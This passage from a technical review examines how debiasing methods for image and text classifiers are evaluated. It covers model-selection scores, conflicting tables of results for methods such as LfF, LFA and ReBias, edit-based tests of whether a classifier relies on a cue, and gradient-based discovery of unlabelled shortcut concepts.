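This score is 70.3% for the BFFHQ example and 0% for the classifier that reads only gender. Averaged over nine methods, selecting by this score instead of average accuracy raised unbiased accuracy on the hardest Colored MNIST setting from 32.04% to 41.34%. On the hardest Waterbirds setting, accuracy on conflicting images rose from 33.31% to 52.13%. On BFFHQ with 0.5% conflicting images, selecting by this score made almost no difference. The gains of 9 and 19 points from selection alone are much larger than DGW's lead over LFA in most settings.

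The score still requires bias labels for the validation set, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unreliable when conflicting samples are rare. A tenth of the BFFHQ training data would contain about ten conflicting faces, so an accuracy near 55% would have a standard error of about 16 points.

The next table compares two sets of results for 0.5% conflicting images. The first and third columns come from Hong and colleagues' DGW preprint. The others come from Lee and colleagues, who used the AC score to choose settings for every method. The BFFHQ figures are for conflicting faces.

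| Method | Colored MNIST, DGW preprint | Colored MNIST, AC score | BFFHQ, DGW preprint | BFFHQ, AC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.2% | 34.6% | 54.5% | 48.8% |
| ReBias | 72.2% | 21.6% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| LfF | 47.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| LFA | 67.4% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 46.8% |

On Colored MNIST, LfF and LFA swap ranks, and ReBias drops from first to last. On BFFHQ, LFA falls below ERM, although its original paper reported 63.87% for it. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of this, because the network also matters. ReBias was designed around convolutional networks, but Lee and colleagues used a fully connected one for the digits. Still, anyone who saw only one pair of columns would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

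Comparisons that mix published scores include methods whose developers may have spent very different amounts of effort on tuning. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, from June 2026, takes baseline results from the original papers where it can, citing fairness. Copying protects the baselines from careless reruns, but it doesn't correct for differences in tuning effort.

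ERM should be tuned as carefully as the method it is compared with. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a library for comparing methods on data from new environments. They warned that if a paper doesn't state its selection rule, the settings may have been chosen on the test set. Bell and colleagues cite this work and a 2023 benchmark by Joshi and colleagues as evidence that ERM can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning.

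The results above only partly support this. In the ReBias reproduction, ERM was slightly ahead once 1% of the training images were conflicting, with 88.05% against 87.61%. With 0.5% conflicting, it scored 73.04%, higher than DGW's score for the same share, although the network and probably the colouring differed. But even after Lee and colleagues tuned it, ERM scored only 34.6% on the hardest Colored MNIST setting, so tuning alone doesn't remove the shortcut when conflicting images are that rare and the network is fully connected.

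### Whether separation caused the gain

A method can raise accuracy on conflicting images without separating any attributes. For example, LfF only reweights the training images, yet it reached 63.6% on BFFHQ, compared with 63.7% for the method in the DGW preprint.

Lee and colleagues improved LfF further by replacing its helper network, a ResNet-18, with a small fully connected network. With 1% conflicting images in BFFHQ, this raised the main network's accuracy on conflicting faces from 60.72% to 66.56%, even though the main network's design stayed the same. The smaller helper was more biased, with a gap of 39 points between aligned and conflicting validation images, compared with 25 for the ResNet-18, so it was better at finding the images that needed extra weight.

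Choosing the training data well may be enough, since ordinary ERM on the samples that Fazla and Hashemi selected outperformed leading debiasing methods. Separation may still be useful, but accuracy alone can't show whether a gain came from separation, better weights or better data. Telling these apart requires either an ablation that changes only the separation or a direct test of what the network uses.

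### Removing a suspected cue

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, from August 2026, tests reliance in text classifiers by editing their inputs. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
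3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. For the remaining patterns, a language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern and keeps the meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.
5. The method compares the classifier's probability for the associated label $y_k$ before and after the edit:

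$$\Delta p=p_\theta(y_k\mid x^{\text{edited}})-p_\theta(y_k\mid x).$$

The classifier counts as using the pattern if the average $\Delta p$ is clearly negative. The correct label hasn't changed, so the probability shouldn't fall.

On MultiNLI, the method found ten patterns associated with a label. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by about ten, yet neither network used it.

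Film reviews served as a control, because words such as "terrible" predict a negative review for a legitimate reason. The method found patterns with similarly strong correlations, but none of the 13 it could test had a significant effect on BERT. The edits preserved the sentiment, so the result shows only that no single pattern was indispensable, not that BERT ignored sentiment words.

Unlike an accuracy score, this test identifies the cue and measures its effect on a particular network. It can also detect reliance that, by Theorem 3, need not affect accuracy. In the shape-and-colour example, changing the colour moves the sum by 0.9 without changing any answer, and a test based on probabilities would detect that change. The equivalent test for DGW would be to show it each test digit in all ten colours and record how the probability of the correct digit changes. DGW's score of 68.9% does not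 show whether it misreads the remaining digits or follows their colour.

The test is reliable only if the edits preserve the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 edits and found that 94 did. If the other 6% changed the label, a classifier that responded correctly could lower the average probability by up to 0.06. The threshold for counting an effect as real is only 0.03, so small effects are uncertain. The method also removes overlapping patterns together, which can exaggerate the effect of each one, and it misses any shortcut that a short program can't describe, such as topic or style.

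### Finding a cue that nobody has labelled

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, from May 2026, looks for shortcuts in image classifiers when nobody knows what they are. It needs a trained network and a set of held-out images with ordinary class labels. Take the class "waterbird":

1. Collect the images that the network calls waterbirds, cut them into patches, and break down the network's activations into about ten recurring patterns, called *concepts*. One might respond to feathers and another to the sea.
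2. Take the network's mistakes, both waterbirds that it missed and landbirds that it called waterbirds.
3. For each mistake, calculate how the activations $a$ would have to change to reduce the loss $L$, and take one step of size $d$ in that direction: $a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$.
4. Record which concepts switch on or off.

The step tends to switch the sea concept on for a missed waterbird, which usually has feathers but may lack water, and off for a landbird in front of the sea, which already has water. A concept's *bias score* is the average of how consistently it switches on for missed waterbirds and off for false alarms. The method treats concepts that score above 0.55 as biased.

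On Waterbirds, those concepts responded mainly to background, which filled over 80% of their typical patches on average. Suppressing them raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. This is good evidence that the network was using the concepts the method found.

The CelebA result is harder to interpret. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random suppression gave 45.4% with a spread of 17.9 points, so the control does little to rule out chance. The concepts also matched gender only weakly. They seemed to capture the length and shape of hair, which is partly related to gender but isn't the attribute the benchmark labels. If the network relies on hair length, worst-group accuracy by gender measures that reliance only indirectly.

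Worst-group accuracy can't be calculated without group labels, so this method is mainly useful for suggesting which groups to examine. Its suggestions still need checking. On Colored MNIST, no concept in an unbiased network scored above 0.7, but scores between 0.55 and 0.7 could still be false alarms. The method also has trouble with attributes that are spread across an image, and it uses only the network's mistakes. If every held-out waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, a network that relied only on the background would make almost no mistakes for the method to analyse.
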